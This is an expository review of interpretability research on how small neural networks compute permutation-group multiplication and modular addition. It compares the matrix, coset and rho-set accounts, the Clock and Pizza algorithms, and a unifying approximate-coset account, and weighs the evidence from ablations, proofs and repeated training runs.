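A group representation assigns a matrix $\rho(x)$ to every member of a group so that combining members corresponds to multiplying matrices: $\rho(xy)=\rho(x)\rho(y)$. Take three objects, and let $x$ swap positions 2 and 3 and $y$ swap positions 1 and 2. Then $xy$ sends 1 to 3, 3 to 2 and 2 to 1, and the matrices that shuffle a list of three numbers in the same way satisfy

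$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&1&0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\1&0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. For a permutation matrix, it counts the objects that stay in place. With three objects, the trace is 3 for the identity, 1 for a swap and 0 for a permutation that moves all three. The character of the group representation is the function that maps each member of the group to the trace of its matrix.

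None of these matrices changes a list of three equal numbers. If we remove that direction, we get a smaller group representation made of 2×2 matrices, whose traces are each one lower, at 2, 0 and −1. This representation is irreducible, meaning it cannot be split further. $S_5$ has seven irreducible representations. The trivial one assigns 1 to every permutation. The sign assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. The standard one has 4×4 matrices and comes from five objects in the same way as the 2×2 one comes from three. Multiplying its matrices by the sign gives another, called standard-sign. The other three have dimensions 5, 5 and 6.

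### The matrix explanation

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks compute the answer in three steps:

1. Convert $x$ and $y$ to the matrices $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$.
2. Multiply them to get $\rho(xy)$.
3. Give each possible answer $z$ the score $\mathrm{tr}\,\rho(xyz^{-1})$.

In the example with three objects, the right answer scores 2, the three swaps score 0, and the two remaining permutations score −1. The right answer also has the highest score in larger groups. Repeating any permutation enough times leads back to the identity, so the eigenvalues of its matrix all have absolute value 1. The trace is the sum of these eigenvalues, so for a $d\times d$ matrix it is at most $d$, and it equals $d$ only for the identity matrix. The matrix $\rho(xyz^{-1})$ is the identity when $z=xy$. No other answer ties with the right one if the group representation is faithful, meaning that it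 gives every permutation a different matrix. The sign is not faithful, and on its own it leaves 60 permutations tied for the highest score. A network can add up the scores from several group representations, since the right answer gets the highest score in each. An algorithm already known from networks trained on modular addition is the special case in which the matrices are rotations.

The first and third steps need only linear operations, but the second multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. For the sign, Chughtai and colleagues could show how ReLU neurons do this. If $s$ and $t$ are each 1 or −1, then

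$$2st=\mathrm{ReLU}(s+t)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-s-t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(t-s)$$

They expected larger matrices to work similarly but did not work out how.

They examined one $S_5$ network closely. Its scores correlated with the characters of the standard representation (0.77) and the sign representation (0.51), but not with any others. These two directions explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and removing the rest did not increase the loss. The input weights could have spanned 120 dimensions but used only 17: 16 for the entries of the standard representation's 4×4 matrices and one for the sign. Of the 128 neurons, 119 were used for the standard representation, seven were used for the sign, and two were always off.

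The ablations tested the second step. Removing the part of the hidden activations that encodes $\rho(xy)$ for the standard group representation raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55, which is higher than the 4.79 of a network that gives all 120 answers equal probability. Removing the parts that encode $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$ separately made no difference. The network therefore depends on information about the product, although this accounts for only 11% of the variance in the standard neurons. But a network could obtain this information without multiplying matrices.

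Chughtai and colleagues then trained 56 networks, using four seeds for each combination of two architectures and seven groups. The groups were $S_5$, the permutations of six objects, the even permutations of five, and four groups of polygon symmetries. For every group and architecture, the matrix entries explained on average at least 93% of the variance in the input and output weights. The explanation fitted the scores less well. The 84.8% was the highest figure among the four $S_5$ networks with this architecture, and the others reached 39%, 59% and 60%. Chughtai and colleagues say the shortfall arises because ReLU neurons can only approximate matrix multiplication.

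### What varied over 50 seeds

Networks trained on $S_5$ with fifty more random seeds most often learned two group representations, typically the sign and the standard, though some learned more. The standard-sign and the two five-dimensional representations appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. The networks usually learned the sign representation first, but the order of the others varied. Across the seven groups, transformers consistently learned fewer representations than the simpler networks, despite having more parameters.

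Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to learn simpler group representations, and they measured simplicity by dimension. They predicted that networks would learn no representation with more than four dimensions, and that whether they learned the standard or the standard-sign, which both have four, would be arbitrary. Instead, networks often learned five-dimensional representations, and they learned the standard clearly more often than the standard-sign. The second result was especially puzzling because the standard-sign performs better for weights of a given size.

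Chughtai and colleagues concluded that universality holds in its weak form but not its strong form, because every network seemed to run the same three-step algorithm while the matrices differed between seeds. They had found only two of the six group representations that a network could use in the first $S_5$ network, so they recommended checking many networks before claiming to know how a behaviour arises.

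### The coset explanation

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) copied the experimental setup for $S_5$ and $S_6$ but concluded that the networks sort permutations into classes and compare the classes, rather than multiplying matrices.

A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group. Among the six permutations of three objects, the two that leave position 3 alone form a subgroup $H$. Multiplying both members of $H$ by a permutation $g$ gives a coset, written $gH$ if $g$ is on the left and $Hg$ if it is on the right. The left cosets divide the six permutations into three pairs by where they send the object in position 3, while the right cosets pair them by which object ends up in position 3.

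Suppose a neuron in an $S_5$ network detects whether $xy$ moves the object in position 5 to position 1. First $y$ moves the object to position $y(5)$. Then $x$ moves it to position 1 only if $y(5)$ equals $x^{-1}(1)$, the position that $x$ sends to 1. The neuron can do this by assigning the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions and subtracting the number for $y(5)$ from the number for $x^{-1}(1)$. The difference is zero exactly when $xy$ moves the object from 5 to 1. The number for $x^{-1}(1)$ depends only on which right coset contains $x$, and the number for $y(5)$ depends only on which left coset contains $y$.

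ReLU turns negative differences into zero, so in this account other neurons have to cover those cases. When a neuron is active, $xy$ does not move the object from 5 to 1, and the neuron's output weights lower the score of every $z$ that does. There are 25 such tests, one for each combination of starting position and destination. Every wrong answer loses points on at least one test, and the right answer never loses any. Other neurons use different subgroups, and the sign neurons use the subgroup of even permutations.

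To find such neurons, Stander and colleagues measured how much a neuron's input weights vary within the cosets of each subgroup $H$:

$$C_H(f)=\frac{\sum_{gH}\mathrm{Var}(f\text{ within }gH)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

where $f$ is the neuron's $l_i$ or $r_i$. A value of zero means that the weights are constant on every coset. $S_5$ has 156 subgroups, so they could try them all. In 128 networks trained on $S_5$ and 100 trained on $S_6$, more than 99.2% of neurons had a value below 1 for some subgroup, and most of these were below one millionth. When they removed the few neurons above 1, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks. That was an easy test, since it removed so little. With a far stricter cutoff, the median network lost 42 of its 128 neurons and was still always right.

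They also intervened on the networks to test the coset account. If it is right, exchanging the weights for the two inputs should ruin performance, because one set encodes right cosets and the other left cosets. Reversing the sign of one set should ruin it too, while reversing both should do no harm, because the two numbers still cancel. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should improve performance, because each neuron would then respond to negative differences as well. All these predictions were correct.

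Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits their account equally well. In the standard representation, the trace of $\rho(xyz^{-1})$ is one less than the number of objects that $xyz^{-1}$ leaves in place. That number is also the number of objects that $xy$ and $z$ send to the same place, so counting shared cosets produces the same scores as computing traces. Except for the sign of a permutation, they found no evidence that the networks store or multiply matrices.

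They also pointed to facts that the matrix account does not predict, above all that weights are constant on cosets. Neurons for one subgroup, the symmetries of a pentagon, aligned with one group representation in some runs and another in others. Under the matrix account, these would be two circuits, even though the neurons behave identically. Chughtai and colleagues had seen input weights cluster by cosets in their plots, but the subgroup changed from run to run, and they were unsure whether the clusters meant anything.

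### How the two explanations fit together

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. The matrix account does not explain the ReLU step. The coset account does not specify which numbers a neuron should assign to the cosets. Many choices would cancel in the right places, but some of those would work badly. The coset account also leaves the output weights largely unspecified and omits the bias.

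What both teams had missed is a set of vectors that the matrices merely rearrange. For three objects, the 2×2 matrices are the rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle, and they permute its three corners. For five objects, the standard group representation permutes five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues call such a set a $\rho$-set. In the networks they could explain, each neuron takes two vectors $u$ and $v$ from a $\rho$-set $\mathcal B$, and all the neurons for that set share one direction $p$. Up to scale, the weights are

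$$l(x)=u^{\top}\rho(x)p,\qquad r(y)=-p^{\top}\rho(y)v,\qquad w(z)=-u^{\top}\rho(z)v$$

There is a neuron, or a group of neurons that act as one, for every pair $(u,v)$. Now $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$ only rearrange the vectors in $\mathcal B$, so we can relabel them and the sum over all pairs becomes

$$\mathrm{score}(z)=-\sum_{u,v\in\mathcal B}u^{\top}\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,v\;\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[p^{\top}(u-v)\big]$$

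The inputs and the answer now appear only in the combination $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which is the identity exactly when $z=xy$. The sum penalises any overlap between $u$ and the transformed $v$ unless $u=v$. If $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$ is the identity, the large overlaps are those of vectors with themselves, which carry no penalty. Any other permutation moves some vectors onto different ones, and the sum penalises these overlaps. Wu and colleagues prove that the right answer has the highest score for certain group representations, including the standard one.

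The coset neuron above is an example. For the standard group representation, projecting the five vectors onto $p$ gives the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The permutations that leave $u$ in place form a subgroup, so $l(x)$ is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found. It is also a weighted sum of the entries of $\rho(x)$, as Chughtai and colleagues found. Neither property implies the other, but Wu and colleagues prove that input weights with both properties must have this form. In this account, $p$ is also the same for every pair, which makes the neurons work as a whole.

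It also explains two oddities. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)=\tfrac12(t+|t|)$ and the $t$ terms cancel in the sum, replacing ReLU with the absolute value just doubles the scores, which lowers the loss of a network that is already right. The other is the preference for the standard over the standard-sign. What matters is the size of the smallest $\rho$-set, because a complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors:

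| Group representation | Dimension | Smallest $\rho$-set | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| First five-dimensional | 5 | 6 | 36 |
| Standard-sign | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| Second five-dimensional | 5 | 12 | 144 |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 |

Wu and colleagues note that ranking the representations by the size of the smallest set matches the order of how often networks learned them over 50 seeds, while ranking them by dimension does not. A layer of 128 neurons is too small for a complete six-dimensional circuit, which would explain why no network learned one. It is also too small for 144 pairs, yet networks learned both five-dimensional representations, so some networks presumably used incomplete circuits.

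### Checking an explanation by proving a bound

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues used each to prove that a network is accurate. The simplest proof runs the network on all 14,400 pairs and needs no explanation. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof. Their method has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which its right answer beats every wrong one.
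3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones, in a way that could change the answer.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin exceeds this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

A wrong explanation cannot raise the guarantee above the true accuracy, but it can make the guarantee useless. The $\rho$-set account saves time in the second step because the idealised score depends only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$. The margin is therefore the same for every pair and needs to be computed for only one.

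They applied this to 100 $S_5$ networks. Checking every pair took 2.2 seconds per network and gave an average accuracy of 100%. The proof from $\rho$-sets took 0.75 seconds, not counting the time needed to label the neurons, and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. The proof from cosets guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network.

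The $\rho$-set account resolves the dispute but describes only some of the networks. Wu and colleagues observed that it did not hold in 45 of the 100 networks. In some of these, the direction $p$ differed between neurons, and those networks tended to have larger weights and a higher loss. In others, some pairs of vectors were missing. Wu and colleagues do not fully understand how these 45 networks reach the right answer. The account also failed in 78% of networks trained on the even permutations of five objects.

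A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of zero is weaker evidence against one, because the problem may be in how researchers turned the informal explanation into an idealised network. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the coset account may have been unnecessarily pessimistic.

They also tested the coset team's interventions by repeating them on networks trained on addition modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except itself and the identity alone, so these networks cannot use a coset circuit. The results were similar:

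| Intervention | Accuracy on $S_5$ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one set | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both sets | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

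Opposite results from the interventions could have refuted the coset account. But the actual results were poor evidence for it, because networks that cannot use cosets produce the same results.

### What recurrence contributed

Both teams could cite recurrence as evidence. All 100 networks that Wu and colleagues examined had neurons built from the entries of one group representation, and all 100 had neurons that were constant on cosets. If we take each property as a sign of the corresponding algorithm, Laplace's rule gives each algorithm a probability of 101/102, or 0.99, of appearing in the next network. The algorithms are incompatible, so these probabilities cannot both be right. The networks shared two compatible properties of their weights, and each team had inferred a whole algorithm from one of them. Training more networks would not have helped, because every new one would have fitted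 both explanations.

Other kinds of evidence settled the matter. Wu and colleagues worked out exactly which combinations of matrix entries each neuron uses, which the matrix account had not specified. They also tested the interventions on networks that could not contain the proposed mechanism. When they tried to prove a bound, they found gaps that the earlier tests had missed, including some in their own account. This evidence concerns how completely an explanation describes a network and does not depend on how many networks share the explanation.

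Comparing networks did help in another way, because the frequencies over 50 seeds favored an account based on the size of $\rho$-sets over one based on dimension. That evidence came from differences between the networks, since a pattern shared by every seed could not have distinguished the two accounts.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, open their case for common auditing standards with this dispute between two peer-reviewed papers. They describe the two explanations as partly correct but impossible to compare because of their experimental methods. That seems too pessimistic, since the teams used the same task and architecture, and Wu and colleagues could state precisely how the two observations are related. But the dispute does support one of their proposed guidelines, which is to run a method where it ought to fail.

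### Predicting the outcome before training

Chughtai and colleagues had suggested that it might be possible to anticipate a network's features before training. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, partly achieved this. Their prediction concerns the 120-dimensional space of possible input weights, in which each irreducible group representation of dimension $d$ occupies a subspace of $d^2$ dimensions. They can calculate the projection onto this subspace from the group alone:

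$$P=\frac{d}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\overline{\chi(g)}\,R(g)$$

where $|G|$ is the number of members of the group, $\chi$ is the character, the bar denotes the complex conjugate, and $R(g)$ is the matrix that replaces every member $x$ with $gx$.

The task keeps the same form if we multiply the first input by any $g$ on the left and the second by any $h$ on the right, because the answer $xy$ becomes $g(xy)h$. Jeong and colleagues prove that only these subspaces and their combinations respect this symmetry. A network also needs a faithful set of group representations. On $S_5$, the two smallest subspaces that meet both conditions are those of the standard and standard-sign representations, with 16 dimensions each.

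Training does not have to preserve the symmetry, so the researchers checked networks trained from 20 random seeds. All 20 favoured the standard representation of the group, and a median of 90.5% of the squared norm of the final input weights lay in that representation's subspace, compared with 13.3% expected by chance. When the researchers confined the input weights to this subspace from the start, the median number of steps before the network generalised fell from 64,050 to 150.

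These results make some differences between seeds predictable. Networks that started with more of their weights in the right subspace generalised sooner, and a curve fitted to such runs predicted the median number of steps ordinary runs took to generalise to within 1.4%. But ordinary runs started with about the same small share and took between 27,600 and 160,500 steps, so the curve does not explain why one seed is faster than another.

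The choice between the two candidates was consistent, but Jeong and colleagues do not know why. It did not depend on which had the larger initial share, though they reversed it in all ten runs by raising the standard-sign's initial share to 18%. One possible reason for the default is the number of neurons that a complete circuit needs, 25 against 100. It cannot be an absolute rule, because two of the four $S_5$ transformers that Chughtai and colleagues trained used the standard-sign and not the standard.

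The results vary less here than over the earlier 50 seeds, partly because Jeong and colleagues asked which of two candidates came to dominate, whereas Chughtai and colleagues counted every group representation whose character had a correlation above 0.005 with the scores. Eight of the 20 new runs generalised with between 33% and 58% of their weights in the predicted subspace, so other representations could account for much of the remainder.

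Knowing the subspace would not have resolved the original dispute, because matrix multiplication, coset comparison and $\rho$-sets can all use the same 16 dimensions, as can a network in which $p$ differs from neuron to neuron. The method also requires the group to be visible in the inputs. If the inputs first pass through an ordinary encoder, the calculated subspace is no better than a random one of the same size.

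## Whether networks trained on modular addition share one algorithm

Addition modulo $n$ starts again from 0 after $n-1$, like the hours on a clock, so 5 + 9 = 2 modulo 12. The task is simpler than combining permutations because the order of the inputs doesn't matter, and it has become a standard test case for working out a network's algorithm. In early 2023, researchers thought networks used one algorithm for it. Later that year, networks seemed to use at least two, and in 2025 they again seemed to share one, though it was more abstract.

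### Clock: adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and found that it placed the numbers on circles. On a circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $\theta_a=2\pi ka/n$. With $n=12$ and $k=1$, this is an ordinary clock face with steps of 30°. The algorithm, which later acquired the name Clock, adds 5 and 9 as follows:

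1. Place the inputs at 150° and 270°.
2. Add the angles. The result is 420°, which is the same as 60°.
3. Score each possible answer $c$ by the cosine of the angle between 60° and its own position. The answer 2 sits at 60° and scores 1. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle, so the second step requires multiplication, as in $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b-\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$. According to Nanda and colleagues, the attention and MLP layers perform this multiplication together. The score of $c$ is then $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$.

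A single circle gives the right answer only a slightly higher score than its neighbours. Modulo 113, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. Adding the scores from several circles helps, because answers that are close on one circle can be far apart on another. Modulo 12, if the right answer is 2, the answers 1 and 3 each score 0.87 on the first circle. A second circle with $k=5$ has steps of 150°, so they score −0.87 there and 0 in total. The right answer has a total score of 2, and the best wrong answers, 0 and 4, each have a total score of 1.

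The network trained on addition modulo 113 used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of cosines at these frequencies explained 95% of the variance in its scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance. When they removed all the others, performance improved slightly.

### Pizza: averaging the inputs

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, examined a transformer with constant attention weights. Its attention layer could add the two embeddings but not multiply them. The network still learned to add modulo 59, using an algorithm they called Pizza.

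This algorithm also places 5 and 9 at 150° and 270°, but then takes their midpoint, which lies at 210°, half a radius from the centre. All other pairs that sum to 2 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, some at 210° and others, such as the midpoint of 0 and 2, at 30°. Doubling 30° gives 60°, the position of the answer 2, and doubling 210° gives 420°, which is the same direction. The points closest to each answer's line form two opposite slices of the circle, like slices of pizza.

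ReLU neurons can approximately double an angle. Two of them can compute an absolute value, and $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. At $t = 210°$, the approximation gives 0.37, while the exact value is 0.5. Trained networks approximate the doubling more closely by using more neurons. In a related network without attention, Zhong and colleagues traced one circle through 44 hidden neurons, whose combined output followed the doubled angle closely.

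The resulting score is

$$\Big|\cos\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\Big|\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$$

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and the second is the Clock score. For 5 and 9, the distance is 0.5, so every score is half as large as in Clock. For 4 and 10, which lie on opposite sides of the circle, the distance is 0. The midpoint of 5 and 11 is also the centre, so the network cannot use this circle to distinguish such pairs, even though 4 and 10 sum to 2, while 5 and 11 sum to 4.

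It compensates in two ways. First, it uses several circles, because inputs that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, accuracy was 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%. Second, each main circle had an "accompanying" circle with twice the frequency. On the accompanying circle, 4 and 10 both sit at 240°, so their midpoint does too. Reversing its direction gives 60°, the position of their sum, 2, on the main circle. These extra circles seem to matter most early in training, since removing them from the finished network lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%.

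### Measuring the difference

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to classify networks automatically. Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between a score's gradients with respect to the two input embeddings. In Pizza, the network uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the two gradients are the same and the measure is 1. In Clock, which multiplies the embeddings, the gradients generally differ. Distance irrelevance compares how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference $a-b$ to how much it varies over all pairs. It is low if the score depends mainly on the difference, as in Pizza.

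| | Constant attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

They then trained networks between these extremes by mixing each attention matrix $M$ with a matrix of ones, $J$:

$$M'=\alpha M+(1-\alpha)J$$

The networks used Pizza at low values of $\alpha$ and Clock at high values, with a sharp transition in between. In wider networks, the transition occurred at a higher $\alpha$. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because an attention weight is a single number at any width. However, after several tries, they found a network of width 1,024 with ordinary attention that used Pizza by both measures. Other networks fell between the two types, possibly because some of their circles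 worked like Clock and others like Pizza.

These comparisons cover a minority of the trained networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones, had embeddings that counted as circular. The rest had embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves. A later explanation for the curves is that plots of the embeddings sometimes combine two directions with different frequencies. That may explain the shapes, but it doesn't explain why so few networks counted as circular, because the test for circularity is applied to each direction separately.

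### One formula for both kinds of neuron

The case for reuniting the two algorithms begins with individual neurons. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that the input to a typical first-layer neuron, before the ReLU, has the form

$$\cos(\theta_a+\varphi)+\cos(\theta_b+\psi)$$

and that its output weight for the answer $c$ is proportional to $\cos(\theta_c+\varphi+\psi)$. The phases $\varphi$ and $\psi$ differ between neurons. They call this a simple neuron. It fitted the first layers of networks with constant attention, with ordinary attention and with no attention at all. Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, had fitted their neurons with products of waves, as one would expect if attention had already multiplied the inputs.

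A short calculation shows how one formula can produce both kinds of score. It is easiest if each neuron squares its input instead of applying ReLU. Take many neurons of one frequency, with phases spread evenly around the circle, and average their contributions to the score of $c$. If every neuron has equal phases ($\varphi=\psi$), the average is

$$\tfrac12\big[1+\cos(\theta_a-\theta_b)\big]\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$$

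If the two phases are independent, it is

$$\tfrac12\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$$

The first expression depends on the difference between the inputs and vanishes when they are opposite, as in Pizza. The second is the Clock score. Networks with partly related phases fall in between. For the independent case with ReLU, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that the network gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as its width grows.

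*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that add the two inputs' embeddings before applying any weights. This architecture forces each neuron to have the same phase for both inputs. The output phase was twice the input phase, as the formula requires.

The simple neuron therefore makes Clock and Pizza look more like two ends of one range than two separate algorithms. It also suggests that multiplication doesn't have to happen in the attention layer, because squaring a sum produces a product, and ReLU is nonlinear enough to have a similar effect.

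### Approximate cosets

McCracken and colleagues go further and propose that all these networks follow one abstract algorithm, which is based on cosets. Modulo 12, for example, the numbers with the same remainder on division by 4, such as 0, 4 and 8, form a coset. A wave with frequency 3 is 1 on 0, 4 and 8, 0 on the odd numbers and −1 on 2, 6 and 10. A neuron that applies a ReLU to this wave is therefore active only on the coset containing 0, 4 and 8.

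A wave with frequency 5 divides the numbers less neatly. It is 1 at 0, 0.87 at 5 and 7, 0.5 at 10 and 2, and zero or negative elsewhere. The five numbers where it is positive can be reached from 0 in at most two steps of 5 in either direction. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Its members are close to one another when we count in steps of 5, but they are not equivalent.

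The Chinese remainder theorem explains how to combine such classes. Since 12 is 3 × 4, and 3 and 4 have no common factor, we can identify a number modulo 12 by its remainders modulo 3 and modulo 4. For example, the sum of 5 and 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 4. From 0 to 11, the numbers with that remainder modulo 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and those with it modulo 4 are 2, 6 and 10. Only 2 is in both lists, so the sum is 2 modulo 12.

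The approximate version replaces exact cosets with approximate ones. With frequencies 1 and 5, the sets centred on the right answer, 2, are {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} and {0, 2, 4, 7, 9}. Both sets contain 0, 2 and 4, but 2 has the highest total because it is at the centre of both. The scores are the same as in the Clock example with two circles, but the abstract algorithm does not specify how a network computes them.

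### How many frequencies are enough

McCracken and colleagues also estimate how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose it picks $m$ frequencies at random and adds their cosines with equal weight. With probability at least $\rho$, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than $\delta m$ if

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

With $\rho=1/2$ and $\delta\approx0.156$, this reduces to $m>\ln n$. For $n=113$, the minimum is five frequencies, the number Nanda and colleagues found. The derivation relies on approximations, and other choices of $\rho$ and $\delta$ would give other numbers, so the growth with $\ln n$ matters more than the exact match. In experiments with moduli up to several thousand, logarithmic curves fitted the number of frequencies well.

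MLPs with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding were an exception, learning all of the roughly $n/2$ frequencies. Adding an embedding or a second hidden layer sharply reduced the number, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. The logarithmic result also does not distinguish between Clock and Pizza, because it assumes that each circle contributes the Clock score without specifying how the network computes it.

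Their broadest test covered MLPs and both kinds of transformer, with one to four layers and ten seeds for each combination of learning rate and weight decay. They replaced the input to every neuron with fitted waves, and for most settings the network still got every sum right. In MLPs, separate waves in $a$ and $b$ were enough at every depth. The later layers of transformers also required waves in $a+b$, the quantity Clock computes.

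### The shape of a group of neurons

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared the algorithms by examining all the neurons of one frequency together. Each pair of inputs modulo 59 gives one point, whose coordinates are the inputs to these neurons, and all the pairs form a cloud of 3,481 points. The cloud is a disc if the phases are equal, because the neurons receive only the sum of two points on a circle, which is what Pizza computes. If the phases are independent, the neurons receive both angles separately and the cloud is a torus, the surface of a ring. If the network had already added the angles, as in Clock, the cloud would be a circle.

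They measured these shapes with Betti numbers, which count a shape's separate pieces, loops and enclosed voids. A disc has the numbers (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). Across 100 seeds at each depth, the first layer mostly formed a disc in transformers with either constant or ordinary attention. In deeper networks, later layers increasingly formed a circle. The same group concludes in a workshop abstract that both architectures contain both motifs. In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues describe Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like interactions in later layers and in the output.

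Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had used as their main examples. In both, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in a group of first-layer neurons, and the points formed a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

This is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments on the same network. With only one circle left, the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference between the inputs. If its neurons received only a disc, it should have failed on opposite pairs. The remaining 1% of the variance may matter, as did the small share that encoded the product in Chughtai and colleagues' permutation network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did find that some first-layer neurons in transformers with ordinary attention combine a simple wave with a Clock-like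 one. One could test this by removing everything outside the disc from the Clock network and checking whether it starts to fail on opposite pairs.

The statistics are also more mixed than the conclusion. For 703 networks of each architecture, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. They then measured the distance between the architectures' distributions, where 0 means identical. The distance was 0.03 between the two kinds of transformer, and at least 0.17 between either of them and an MLP that receives the embeddings side by side. For gradient symmetricity, however, the distance between the transformers was 0.78, more than half the distance between either of them and that MLP. The two kinds of transformer are therefore very similar in where their neurons are most active, but clearly different in how their outputs respond to each input.

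### Why waves should recur at all

All of these accounts agree that neurons learn waves of a single frequency. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) offer a reason based on a network's margin, which is the smallest amount, over all input pairs, by which the right answer's score exceeds the highest wrong answer's score. Scaling up the weights is enough to increase the margin, so Morwani and colleagues fix the total size of the weights and ask which network has the largest margin.

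They prove that for a network with one hidden layer of at least $4(p-1)$ squaring neurons, trained on every pair modulo a prime $p$, all the maximum-margin solutions have two properties:

- Each neuron's input and output weights contain only one frequency.
- At least one neuron uses each possible frequency.

An earlier theorem links the margin to training by showing that if the penalty on large weights is very small, the weights that minimise the loss have a margin close to the maximum. Morwani and colleagues construct a solution that gets every sum right without single-frequency neurons, but it has a smaller margin, so this kind of training should not produce it.

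This proof gives a better reason to expect recurrence than a count of seeds does, because it explains what the seeds have in common. It applies to networks with squaring neurons, trained on the complete set of pairs, under an unusual measure of the size of the weights. Its prediction that networks use every frequency matches the one-layer MLPs without an embedding but not the transformer modulo 113, which used five of the 56 available. The theory also does not favour either Clock or Pizza in transformers, since both use single-frequency waves. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) still described the emergence of these features as lacking a precise explanation, and proposed one based on how networks acquire features one after another during training.

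### What the abstract algorithm predicts

One way to test the unified account is to check what it predicts if we delete all but one circle from a network's embedding. The approximate Chinese remainder theorem implies that accuracy should fall, because one frequency rarely separates the right answer from its neighbours by much. Clock implies that failures should not depend on the difference between the inputs, and Pizza implies that they should be concentrated among pairs of inputs on opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues ran this experiment on two networks, and one result matched Clock while the other matched Pizza. The unified account is compatible with both results because it implies nothing about which sums will fail.

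Some ablations cannot distinguish between the accounts. For example, removing the five key frequencies should ruin performance under Clock, Pizza and the abstract algorithm. Replacing neurons with fitted waves is a more demanding test, but it used each neuron's own frequency and phases. It therefore supports the formula for simple neurons together with thousands of fitted values, which is a much more detailed explanation than the abstract algorithm. Accuracy is also a lenient standard. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that networks built from cosines, square waves or a mixture of the two all reach perfect accuracy as their width grows, although their margins differ.

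The evidence about frequencies raises a similar doubt. McCracken and colleagues found that networks trained modulo 66 preferred frequencies that produce exact cosets, and they took this as strong support for their account. MLPs trained modulo 91 (7 × 13) from 100,000 seeds showed no such preference, which they took as evidence that networks learn the same thing whether or not the modulus is prime. Because their account fits either result, neither supports it much.

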